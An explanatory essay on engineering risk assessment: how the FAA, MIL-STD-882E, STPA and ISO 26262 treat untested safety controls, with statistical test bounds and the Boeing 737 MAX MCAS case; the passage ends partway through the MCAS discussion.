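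For catastrophic outcomes, the FAA does not let panels rely on such multiplication. Its single-point rule makes the risk high however unlikely the outcome is, and also covers common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts. The rule still applies if the accident also requires an undetectable latent fault, such as a back-up battery that has died without anyone being able to tell.

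The manager may not accept such a risk or hand it to another organisation. The designers have to reduce it, for example by giving each of two redundant computers its own battery.

Counting only proven controls is a sensible response to the limits of testing. The FAA's lowest likelihood band covers probabilities below one in a billion. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate such a rate per hour with 95 per cent confidence, which would take a thousand units running day and night about 340 years. Any claim that a single part is that reliable must therefore rest mostly on argument, and for a new system the argument would have to cover failures nobody has seen yet.

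However, the safeguard applies only once the panel has rated an outcome catastrophic, and the panel decides which outcomes are credible after taking its controls into account. If it assumes a barrier will prevent any fatal collision, it may record a near miss as the worst credible outcome and never apply the single-point rule, even if that barrier depends on the same battery as everything else.

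## Counting planned controls in proportion to the evidence

Passing 20 tests is some evidence that a control works, but not proof, so a panel that counts only verified controls may have to leave it out of the initial rating. The case for partial credit is that the manager is deciding about the system as it will run, with the new control switched on, and a rating without the control describes a system that nobody plans to operate. On the sloping driveway, the owner will use the new electronic brake tonight, and its workshop tests are some reason to expect it to hold.

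Ignoring partly tested controls can also discourage testing. If a control needs 299 clean tests before it counts, the first 298 don't change the rating, and a team that can run only 50 may not bother to run any. A panel also can't rank two new designs if both score zero. With partial credit, every clean test improves the rating a little.

### Target risk

The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, requires programme managers to forecast what their controls will achieve. A programme first records a hazard's initial risk, which stays fixed as a baseline. Its staff then list possible controls and estimate how much each would reduce the risk. The target risk is the level the manager plans to reach with the chosen controls. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists an amended version dated September 2023.

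The programme also records an event risk, which applies to the hardware and software in use on a particular occasion, such as a test or the first delivery to troops. Suppose a missile launcher could fire while its crew is loading it. The programme rates the severity as "catastrophic" and the probability as "occasional", which is a high risk on the department's matrix. Engineers plan to fit an interlock in six months and expect it to make the accident "remote", so the target risk is one level lower, "serious". If the crew tests the launcher next month without the interlock, the event risk is still high, and an official with the authority to accept a high risk must accept it before the test.

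The programme can therefore use the target to guide the design without using it to justify a dangerous test. It must later check that the interlock is in place and works. The Department of Defense allows analysis for this check, as well as testing, demonstration and inspection, so a programme could in principle validate some controls by analysis alone.

### Predicted residual risk

The FAA gives forecasts more weight. Its managers accept the predicted residual risk, which assumes that the planned controls work, so a control that nobody has built yet can change a decision from refusal to approval.

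Planned controls get full credit in the FAA's risk prediction. The panel must explain how each control lowers the risk, and the FAA eventually wants objective evidence to support the explanation. But its instructions for making the prediction include no step for discounting a control that has been through only a few tests. A panel that wants to discount such a control needs a way to turn test results into a number.

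### What a run of clean tests is worth

The formula that gives the number of tests needed for a claim, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, can also be solved for p. The result is the highest failure probability that is still plausible after n independent tests without a failure:

95 per cent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
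| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 14 per cent for 20 tests is an upper bound on the control's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A control that fails 14 per cent of the time would have only a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 20 tests. The true rate may be far lower, but 20 tests are too few to show it. A single failure among the 20 raises the bound to about 22 per cent. A team that allows for one failure needs 473 tests, instead of 299, to get the bound down to 1 per cent.

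### One hazard, four ratings

Suppose new air traffic software assigns altitudes, and about once in a million operations a fault sends two aircraft on crossing routes to the same altitude. A separate program, the monitor, is meant to detect the conflict and block the instruction. Its developer claims that it misses 1 fault in 100, but nobody has tested it. For simplicity, assume that every fault the monitor misses ends in a fatal collision. The monitor then affects only how often collisions happen, so the severity is catastrophic whatever its miss rate.

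The collision rate is the fault rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses a fault. The last row of the table shows the rating after the monitor has caught all 20 test faults.

| Credit for the monitor | Chance of a miss | Collisions per operation | FAA likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Remote |
| Only if verified | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Remote |
| The developer's full claim | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | Extremely remote |
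| 20 clean tests | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Remote |

The tests justify dividing the rate by about seven, not by 100 as the developer wanted. This leaves the hazard in the remote band, which ends at one in 10 million. Nine more clean tests would move it to the next band, because the upper bound drops just below 10 per cent at 29 tests.

For this hazard, the choice of rule may make no difference to the FAA's decision. Even if the developer's claim is accepted in full, the rate is ten times too high for the "extremely improbable" band, the only one in which the agency describes a catastrophic outcome as medium risk. To reach that band, the monitor would have to miss fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, and showing this would take 2,995 tests without a miss.

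On the military matrix, the same 20 tests could change the result. Suppose a programme defines its probability levels per operation and, as the Department of Defense suggests, treats anything below one in a million as "improbable". Without the monitor, the hazard's probability is exactly one in a million, so it is classed as remote and the risk is serious. With credit for 20 tests, it is improbable and the risk is medium, so the manager no longer needs the formal agreement of the users' representative. One clean test would have the same effect, since it lowers the upper bound on the monitor's failure rate from 100 per cent to 95. That is too little evidence to justify removing the need for agreement, and a panel would do better to report how much the hazard's rate has changed than which band it falls in.

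The Department of Defense would not let the programme settle the matter this way, because both the altitude program and the monitor are software. It warns that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Programmes therefore decide how much checking the software needs by combining the severity of the outcome with the amount of control the software has.

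If nothing can intervene when the altitude software goes wrong, it belongs in the category for software with the most control. If an independent monitor has time to intervene, it probably belongs in the next one down. When the outcome is catastrophic, both categories require analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. With several redundant, independent protections, the programme could leave out the code analysis. If the team does not finish the work required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Credit again depends on evidence, in this case finished engineering work rather than a calculated miss rate.

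### Checking the forecast in service

The FAA requires at least one performance target for checking the prediction, even for a low-risk hazard. The panel sets the targets using data from its risk analysis, and the manager who accepts the risk confirms that the targets are a suitable way to measure it. Staff then update the hazard's current risk at each monitoring interval and compare it with the prediction.

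If the altitude software handles two million operations a year, it will produce about two faults a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 150 years for the monitor to catch 299 faults without missing one. If the monitor actually missed 14 per cent of faults, there would be a collision every three or four years.

This is why the FAA tells panels to count milder events. For example, the software might send an aircraft to the wrong altitude, with no other traffic nearby, 1,000 times a year. Staff could then check the monitor against 299 errors in about four months. They would need a way to find the errors the monitor missed, such as replaying each day's recordings through a different program. If the airport or control centre does not collect such data, the panel should add collecting it to the list of planned controls.

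Milder errors are useful only if the monitor catches them in much the same way as dangerous ones. A monitor that compares each aircraft's altitude with its flight plan may catch a lone aircraft at the wrong altitude but miss two aircraft whose flight plans contain the same wrong altitude. If the panel cannot link a target to the hazard, the FAA asks it to find another sound way to check the prediction.

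A weak monitor is only one possible reason for a missed target. The FAA lists others, including a mistaken initial rating, unintended effects of the change and new hazards. If the software produced five faults per million operations instead of one, the collision rate would be five times the forecast even if the monitor worked as well as its developer claimed. Staff therefore need to count all the faults as well as those the monitor misses.

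The larger drawback is that these checks begin with passengers already on board. An operator could reduce the exposure by running the new software alongside the old system for a few months, recording its instructions without sending them to any aircraft. The errors found in that period would count as tests of the monitor, and any it missed would put nobody at risk.

### Prior beliefs

The upper bound leaves out what the panel knew about the monitor before the tests, which an assessor can include by using Bayesian updating. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible miss rates. After the tests, the assessor multiplies each weight by the chance of getting those results if that miss rate were true, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

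A monitor that misses 30 per cent of faults would pass 20 tests in a row less than one time in 1,000, while one that misses 1 per cent would pass them 82 per cent of the time. An assessor who initially thought the two equally likely would be 99.9 per cent sure of the better one after 20 passes. But a monitor that misses 3 per cent would pass all 20 tests 54 per cent of the time, so the same result would raise the assessor's confidence in a 1 per cent monitor over a 3 per cent one only from 50 to 60 per cent. A short run of tests can rule out a terrible control, but it is weak evidence that a control is good rather than mediocre, so that judgement still depends mostly on what the assessor believed before the tests.

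One convenient kind of prior works like a set of imaginary tests that the assessor adds to the real ones. The expected miss rate is then the total misses, real and imaginary, divided by the total tests. In the table, three assessors have the same test results, with no misses.

| Assessor's prior | Expected miss rate before testing | After 20 clean tests | Collisions per operation after 20 | Expected miss rate after 2,000 clean tests |
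|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the developer: 1 miss in 100 imaginary tests | 1% | 0.83% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.048% |
| Has little idea: 1 miss in 2 | 50% | 4.5% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.050% |
| Firmly doubtful: 5 misses in 10 | 50% | 17% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25% |

After 20 tests, the trusting and doubtful assessors' estimates differ by a factor of 20. The doubtful assessor puts the hazard in the remote band and the other two put it in the extremely remote band, although all three saw the same evidence. After 2,000 tests, the other two almost agree, and the doubtful assessor's estimate is within a factor of about five of theirs.

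Assessors who agree on the prior can still disagree about which figure to report. The second assessor expects the monitor to miss 4.5 per cent of faults, but can be 95 per cent sure only that it misses less than 13 per cent. The lower figure is right for predicting the average number of accidents over many such decisions. A panel facing one decision about a fatal collision has good reason to use the higher figure. The panel should state which figure it used, because here the two fall in different bands. It can also describe the strength of the evidence separately from the rate.

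Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of Bayesian problems instead of relying on a single prior. They calculate the worst case, which is the lowest probability in the collection that the software will run without failure in future.

For example, suppose the panel will say only that it is 50 per cent sure the monitor misses no more than 1 fault in 100. Many priors fit that statement. The one that gives the highest expected miss rate after 20 clean tests puts half its weight on a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent and half on about 7 per cent, since a much worse monitor would probably have failed a test and a better one would miss fewer faults. The expected miss rate after the tests is then 2.3 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the worst case before any tests. Under this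 approach, 20 clean tests justify giving the monitor a lot of credit, provided the panel can defend its initial 50 per cent.

That number might come from the way the developers worked. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses a theory in which an assessor estimates the probability that software has no faults from the quality of its development and checking, then combines this probability with a record of failure-free operation to predict how the software will perform. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the monitor is free of faults, the predicted chance that it never fails is at least 90 per cent, however many faults it has to catch. Testing alone could not justify such a long forecast. But the paper proposes experiments to test the theory, so in 2014 there was still a need for evidence that an assessor could derive such a probability from good working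 practices.

### Objections to partial credit

The people who propose a control are often the ones who claim it will work, and they may also choose the tests. A monitor that misses 14 per cent of faults has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a run of 20 tests. If its developers could discard each failed run and start again, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing a clean run within ten attempts. A panel can guard against this by fixing the number of tests beforehand, having outsiders choose the faults and asking to see every run. It can also ask someone with no stake in the project to set the prior. The FAA offers a smaller protection when managers decide not to build a planned control, by requiring the safety document to record any panel member's objection to the decision or to the revised prediction.

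Honest testers can still overstate the evidence by counting tests that are not independent. If the 20 tests consist of four situations repeated five times each, and the monitor always responds to the same situation in the same way, only four of the tests provide new evidence. The upper bound should then be calculated with n = 4, which gives 53 per cent instead of 14 per cent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". If the tests are not independent, software with an unacceptably high probability of failure can still be very likely to pass a long series of them. Salako and Zhao therefore include doubts about independence in the calculation. They derive cautious bounds for software that has passed all its tests,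 and apply them to the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant under different degrees of doubt. Assessors can thus keep the Bayesian method without assuming independence, but they have to decide how doubtful to be.

The multiplication in the altitude example also assumes that the monitor catches real faults at least as well as test faults. Suppose 10 per cent of the faults come from corrupt flight data that the monitor also reads, and it misses all of these. If it misses 1 per cent of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 11 per cent, so the developer's factor of 100 falls to about nine. The FAA's rule on common causes would then make the hazard high risk whatever the rate.

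Testers can reveal this problem by corrupting the flight data and letting the altitude software produce an error from it, which shows whether the corruption also prevents the monitor from detecting the error. Giving the monitor two conflicting altitudes directly shows only whether it can detect a conflict.

But testers can only create faults they have thought of. Suppose they tested the monitor with instructions that conflict as soon as the software sends them. A new fault might delay one instruction, so that both altitudes look safe when the monitor checks them but conflict a minute later. The monitor has not been tested against that fault, and its record against the others may be irrelevant.

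A supporter of partial credit can reply that the panel should credit the monitor only for the kinds of fault in the tests. If these make up 80 per cent of all faults, and the monitor gets no credit for the other 20 per cent, the miss rate is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2, or about 31 per cent. Even a monitor that caught every familiar fault would have a miss rate of 20 per cent. The collision rate would then be 2 × 10⁻⁷, which would leave the hazard in the remote band. This is a sensible way to limit the credit, but the 20 per cent is a guess about faults that nobody has described, and further tests with familiar faults would not improve it.

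## Starting from the possible loss instead of the failure mode

A panel usually starts with a list of things that could go wrong, however much credit it gives a control. If nobody knows how a new system fails, the list has gaps, and no rule about credit can fill them. In the altitude example, the panel could only guess that 20 per cent of faults were of kinds nobody had described.

An assessor can avoid some of this guessing by starting from the possible loss. Anyone who lives below a steep driveway knows that a runaway car could kill someone, even if they have never heard of electronic parking brakes. The assessor can therefore rate the severity before working out how the brake might fail.

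In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that panels should rate hazards by starting from possible losses instead of failures. She wants the people with a stake in a system to list the losses they most want to avoid and rank them. Engineers then identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to each loss, and give each hazard the severity of that loss. A panel that starts from failures has to trace a huge number of them forward to possible accidents, and it misses accidents in which nothing fails.

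Suppose a car's electronic brake engages automatically when the driver switches off the engine. The driver leaves the engine running while unloading the shopping, assuming the brake is on, and the car rolls away. The brake worked as designed, so a table of brake failures would not include this accident.

### How the analysis works

Leveson's method for finding such accidents is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a loss of control over the system, which a broken part may or may not have caused. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, applied it to the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk army helicopter whose computers carry the pilots' commands to the rotors. Leveson was a co-author. The analysis has four steps:

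1. List the losses and hazards. The team chose two losses, which were serious damage to the helicopter and death or significant injury. Two hazards could lead to either: the helicopter comes too close to the ground or another object, or the crew loses control of it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The crew controls the automatic systems through the cockpit displays and switches, and the automatic systems control the machinery.
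3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out why a person or computer might act that way. Often they have a mistaken picture of what the system is doing.

The helicopter's de-icing system shows what the last two steps add. If one of the two main generators stops while the rotor blades need de-icing, the crew uses a generator on the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine. The manufacturer's safety report covered failure of this unit from chafing. The STPA team asked what would happen if the unit worked but the crew did not switch its generator on. The crew might not know, for example, that ice was forming or that the normal protection had stopped working. To prevent this, designers have to improve the cockpit warnings,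 because a tougher auxiliary unit would not help.

### What the official assessors called improbable

The official assessors rated a loss of the displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, crediting redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that redundancy protects against parts wearing out but not against a bad design, because both copies have the same flaw. Rigorous development helps programmers follow the specification, but she says that almost all software-related accidents come from flaws in the specification.

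The assessors also rated the loss of communications, heading or information about the helicopter's condition as relatively unlikely. Yet a 1994 friendly-fire accident had involved a loss of communication between a Black Hawk's crew, F-15 pilots and controllers aboard a radar aircraft. According to Leveson, the STPA team found realistic and "relatively likely" ways for every failure the assessors had considered improbable to happen.

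"Relatively likely" is an estimate of likelihood from someone who thinks likelihood can't be predicted accurately. The missing scenarios are stronger evidence. If the official assessors left out several ways to lose the flight display, their estimate was probably too low, whatever the correct figure was.

They also rated failures one at a time. A crew in thick dust might cope with losing either the altitude or the airspeed reading, but not both. A system with 1,000 possible failures has 499,500 pairs, too many to rate individually. Analysts who start from a hazard can narrow the search to combinations that could lead to it.

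Leveson's other case is a naval vessel with a software-based positioning system. The vessel went into service based on the official assessment, while the people responsible ignored a separate STPA study. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" a scenario in the study, but she gives no details, so it is hard to tell how closely they match. An analysis that lists enough scenarios will contain something similar to most accidents.

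### Rating the strength of controls

Both of the Black Hawk hazards can kill, so both are catastrophic. A panel that starts from losses may therefore give many hazards the top rating, as it would if it gave no credit for controls. It then needs another way to rank them, and the usual one, an estimate of likelihood, can be badly wrong for a new system.

*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, gives the example of the Boeing 787's new lithium-ion batteries. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right and the failures were independent, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

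Leveson suggests replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that designers could use against each cause. She offers this scale as one possibility:

| Rank | Strongest control available |
|---|---|
| 1 | Design that eliminates the cause, with high assurance |
| 2 | Design that makes the cause rarer or keeps it under control |
| 3 | Design or procedures that detect the cause and limit its effects |
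| 4 | Training and procedures only |

One of Leveson's examples involves the pedals, which pilots use to stop the main rotor's torque from turning the helicopter. The unsafe action is not pushing the pedals far enough, so that the helicopter hits the ground or an obstacle. Leveson lists five reasons the crew might not notice the mistake and suggests controls for them. She does not rank these controls, but her scale implies the ranks below.

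| Why the crew does not notice | Suggested control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Redundancy and fault-tolerant design | 2 |
| The instruments work but show too little | Better displays, checked by a human factors expert | 2 |
| The crew misunderstands how the computers will carry out its commands | Better displays, plus training | 2, with 4 as a back-up |
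| The crew is confused about which mode the automation is in | Better system design and feedback | 2 |
| The controls give wrong or insufficient feedback | Better system design and feedback | 2 |

The panel would rate this hazard as catastrophic, with rank 2 controls available. In another of Leveson's examples, the flight computers may hold a command for too long and upset the speed of the main rotor, because they have not detected that the helicopter has already reached the desired state. She proposes a check for false readings and two alerts to the crew. All three detect the problem after it has begun, so they seem to belong in rank 3, which is weaker. The panel would have a reason to look for a better design even without a failure rate for the computers.

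Leveson had already used a similar approach for NASA, to compare hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Past missions were little help because the designs used new technology and introduced new hazards, such as onboard nuclear power. Experts rated each safety measure on its potential effectiveness, cost and difficulty. In a separate project on air traffic tools, her team asked whether a new tool would introduce new failure modes and, if so, whether engineers understood them well enough to design protection. A panel can answer that they do not, even when it cannot list the failure modes.

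### A revised matrix

Gregorian and Yoo turn Leveson's scale into points. A control that makes the cause rarer through design earns 3, one that detects it and responds earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Each type counts only once, so the maximum is 6. The total replaces likelihood on the military risk matrix: 0 corresponds to "frequent", 1 to "probable", 2 or 3 to "occasional", 4 or 5 to "remote" and 6 to "improbable". If the controls would remove the cause altogether, the analysts mark it as eliminated.

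One example applies this method to a hypothetical military helicopter. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls and loses control of the aircraft. Without controls, this scenario is catastrophic and scores 0, which makes it a high risk. The proposed controls are a system that warns of developing problems (2 points), an emergency system that acts if the pilot does not (2 points) and training (1 point). The first two are both detection systems and count only once, so the total is 3, or "occasional".

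The paper also estimates how severe the outcome would be with each control on its own, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible). The three controls score 4, 3 and 2. The average is 3, or "marginal", so the scenario drops from high risk to medium.

Averaging the scores can make the rating worse when training is added. A second training course that also scored 2 for severity would lower the average to 2.75, which the method rounds down to 2. The outcome would become "critical" and the risk "serious".

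The severity scores are also hard to defend. Gregorian and Yoo point out that a guard rail on a cliff path makes falls rarer but does not make a fall less harmful, whereas a safety net does. By the same reasoning, a warning that helps a pilot keep control does not make a crash less severe. Yet they score the warning system as reducing the severity from catastrophic to negligible.

The thesis counts 30 of its 67 scenarios as eliminated, although nobody had built the helicopter or any of its controls. In one of these scenarios, a wounded pilot slumps onto the flight controls, and the thesis assumes that the aircraft would detect this and then fly itself or hand over to a remote operator. The thesis describes its matrix as a best case and says that a real rating must reflect the controls a programme actually applies. It recommends that one group of people rate the controls and another rate the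 severity, to make the scores harder to manipulate.

Even with these precautions, the panel must judge whether an untested control will work. A redundant sensor gets 3 points whether it fails one time in 10 or one time in 1,000. Leveson acknowledges that her method assumes the controls will affect the likelihood of the hazard. She argues that this is better than applying old failure rates to a new system or making up probabilities, and that testing can improve the ratings later. Her argument is convincing while engineers are still choosing a design. Once they have test results, an upper bound on the failure rate gives a manager more information than a rank.

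### When every device works as designed

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) defines risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its safety limits, and no longer by the probability of failure. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

Workers were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, which burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle until the reactor exploded. All the protective devices had worked as designed until then.

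Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, and people at the plant still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. An analyst who started from the possible explosion would not have needed to know about the reaction. They could have asked how gas would escape if the pressure rose for any reason, and might have noticed that the automatic system could stop it from escaping.

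That is easier to say after the explosion, and an analyst in 2014 might have shared the general belief that the reactor was safe. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and monitoring whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, this would have meant checking for changes in the catalyst. The same practice would help a panel relying on an untested control, because its members would know which changes should make them reconsider the rating.

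### How good the evidence is

Leveson concedes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, the usual method in chemical plants. In a HAZOP study, specialists go through a design and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. The comparison she considers most useful took place at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply when another unit tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

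A separate team later applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, but it identified the causes and the necessary corrections. This is impressive, but the researchers used an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP. A fairer trial would also include incidents that HAZOP had predicted, and count how often each method raised false alarms.

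Abrecht and colleagues reported that their Black Hawk study found the same causes as an independent conventional analysis and more, but they looked only at warnings related to the electrical and flight control systems. Gregorian and Yoo could not compare their matrix with a conventional assessment because their helicopter was hypothetical. The studies give engineers good reason to use STPA to look for missing scenarios, but they do not show that its ratings predict accidents better than conventional ones. Leveson wrote in 2019 that she knew of no scientific evaluation of the standard matrix's accuracy either.

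### Reporting how much the panel knows

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, proposes that assessors keep the usual rating and also report how strong the knowledge behind it is. Two hazards can both be rated "catastrophic, remote" even though one rating comes from 30 years of records and the other from 20 tests, and the matrix alone would not show the difference. In a review of risk research, Aven (2016) paid special attention to surprises and unforeseen events.

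Under his criteria, knowledge is strong only if it meets every condition that applies, weak if it has even one serious weakness, and medium otherwise. *Assessing the Strength of Knowledge*, a version written for managers, includes a fifth criterion about scrutiny.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Gross simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful, reliable and relevant | Missing or unreliable |
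| Experts | Broadly agree | Strongly disagree |
| Understanding | Good, with accurate models | Poor, or no useful models |
| Scrutiny | Thorough | Little or none |

For the altitude software, a panel could report strong knowledge that a mid-air collision kills people and weak knowledge of how often the monitor will prevent one. A manager would then see that the doubt is about the control, not the severity.

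The panel can also misjudge how strong its own knowledge is. Before the Moerdijk explosion, the experts agreed about the catalyst and had supporting test results, so they might well have called their knowledge strong. The fifth criterion could have helped only if someone had asked whether the tests still applied to the catalyst then in use.

Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, examined a government report that covers threats from floods to nuclear accidents. The report does not rate the strength of knowledge, although experts have far more experience of Danish weather than of the rarer threats. Taarup warns that readers may prepare too much for some threats and too little for others. But he argues that whether people call knowledge strong or weak depends on the observer rather than the evidence.

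Other researchers have tried to make the judgement more consistent. *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge* (Zeng and Zio, 2020) scores the assumptions, data and understanding behind each basic event in a risk model, then uses a weighted average to score the whole model. The paper tests this method on nuclear plant models. An average makes models easier to compare but can hide one badly understood event among many familiar ones. *A classification system for characterizing the integrity and quality of evidence* (Tekhdi and Aven, 2023) focuses on classifying the evidence itself.

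A manager who reads the rating "catastrophic, remote, weak knowledge" still has to decide whether to stop the project, delay it or go ahead. If the panel moves the hazard to a higher likelihood band because it knows little about the hazard, it is reducing the credit it gives the control to match the evidence. If it leaves the band alone, the manager may ignore the warning about weak knowledge.

Aven has since suggested that assessors also rank the assumptions behind a rating, so that the manager at least knows what to investigate first. For the altitude software, the panel might give the top rank to the assumption that corrupt flight data will not also mislead the monitor.

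## Whether an untested control may lower severity

An alarm on a petrol tank makes a spill less likely, because someone can close the valve in time. A wall around the tank doesn't prevent a spill, but it contains the petrol. A panel that credits both should lower the likelihood for the alarm and the severity for the wall. The monitor on the altitude software is like the alarm, since it makes collisions rarer but no less deadly.

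The distinction depends on which event the panel is rating. The wall limits the harm if the event is a spill, but prevents the event if it is burning petrol reaching the office next door. A panel therefore has to choose the event before it can say which rating a control affects.

Many engineers change the severity rating only if the design changes. They would lower it if the tank held 10 litres instead of 10,000, because a large fire would then be impossible. They would not lower it because of the wall, since the wall may crack and the fire would then be just as severe. Suppose petrol spills once in ten years, the wall fails one time in 100, and any petrol that escapes catches fire. The site can expect a contained spill about once in ten years and a large fire about once in 1,000 years. A worksheet that records only "minor, once in ten years" omits the large fire.

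The FAA's air traffic manual has panels take existing controls into account when they rate severity. This leaves nothing out if the panel also plots the outcome in which the wall fails, as the manual implies it should when it tells panels to plot every credible outcome. The method is riskier for an untested wall. A likelihood can reflect doubt about a control, as it did for the partly tested monitor, but a severity category can't, because the worksheet either lists the fire or omits it.

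### When the control is a person

Suppose a car starts to roll down a steep driveway and its driver, standing nearby, jumps in and brakes. The car may stop at the gatepost or reach the pavement, depending on how quickly the driver responds. The response time therefore affects both how likely a death is and how bad the accident will be. A panel that records the outcome as "dented gatepost" has assumed that the driver will always be quick enough.

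If the panel had counted the driver's response under likelihood, it would have needed a failure rate, such as the one in ten that chemical engineers use for an operator failing to respond to an alarm. Counting the response in the severity rating instead assumes that the driver never fails, and the panel doesn't have to record that assumption.

The assumption can be harmless for something pilots do routinely, such as switching radio frequencies. It is much less safe when the equipment is new and the person has never seen the failure before.

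Under ISO 26262, car engineers rate severity separately from controllability, which is the chance that the driver or someone else nearby can avoid the injury. The table shows how the controllability score affects the integrity level when the event could kill and the driving situation is common. Level D has the most demanding safety requirements.

| Controllability | People who can usually avoid the harm | Integrity level |
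|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Under 90% | D |

Suppose a lane-keeping motor can pull the steering wheel by itself at motorway speed. The severity stays at the top of the scale whether or not drivers can hold the wheel. If the engineers claim that 95 per cent of drivers can hold it, the level drops from D to C. A reviewer can see that the level dropped because of this claim and can ask for the evidence.

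Under the standard's guidance, a test in which 20 drivers meet the fault and all 20 cope is reasonable support for C2. This is a little generous statistically, because even after 20 successes, 14 per cent of drivers could still fail to cope. The same kind of support for C1 would take 299 drivers, which few companies could arrange, so a C1 rating depends more on judgement.

A separate score makes an untested claim about drivers visible, though engineers can still be optimistic and the claim can still lower the safety requirements. Aircraft certification has no equivalent score for pilots, so an assumption about them can be hidden in the severity rating, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

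### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing's remedy included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. It then tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

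Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Two official reviews examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. The NTSB published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) a month later. The FAA had assembled the JATR from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Both reviews relied on preliminary information about the accidents.

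### How Boeing rated it

Boeing gave different failures of MCAS different ratings.

| Failure | Severity | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS does not operate | Minor | No more than 1 in 1,000 |
| MCAS operates when it should not, in normal flight, and moves the stabiliser as far as it can | Major | Remote |
| A failure in conditions that the aircraft seldom enters | Hazardous | No more than 1 in 10 million |

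In aircraft certification, "major" means that the crew has less control or redundancy, or more work to do. Boeing told the NTSB that it chose this rating for three reasons. Pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving because the nose would drop, the control column would get heavier, and a wheel beside them would turn. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

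Boeing also assumed that pilots would act immediately and would not need exceptional skill or strength. It used these assumptions on all its models, and FAA guidance supported them. Boeing therefore rated the hazard's severity as if the pilots had already responded successfully.

For the hazardous failure, Boeing also multiplied the failure rate by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 was enough to meet the target. The JATR objected that the one in 1,000 figure is meant to help engineers choose flight tests, not to show that a failure is rare.

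### Four seconds

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault, usually one second to recognise it and three to react. According to the JATR, manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

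The first automatic movements on the two accident flights lasted about ten and nine seconds. At the same rate, the stabiliser would have moved about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far as Boeing had allowed for.

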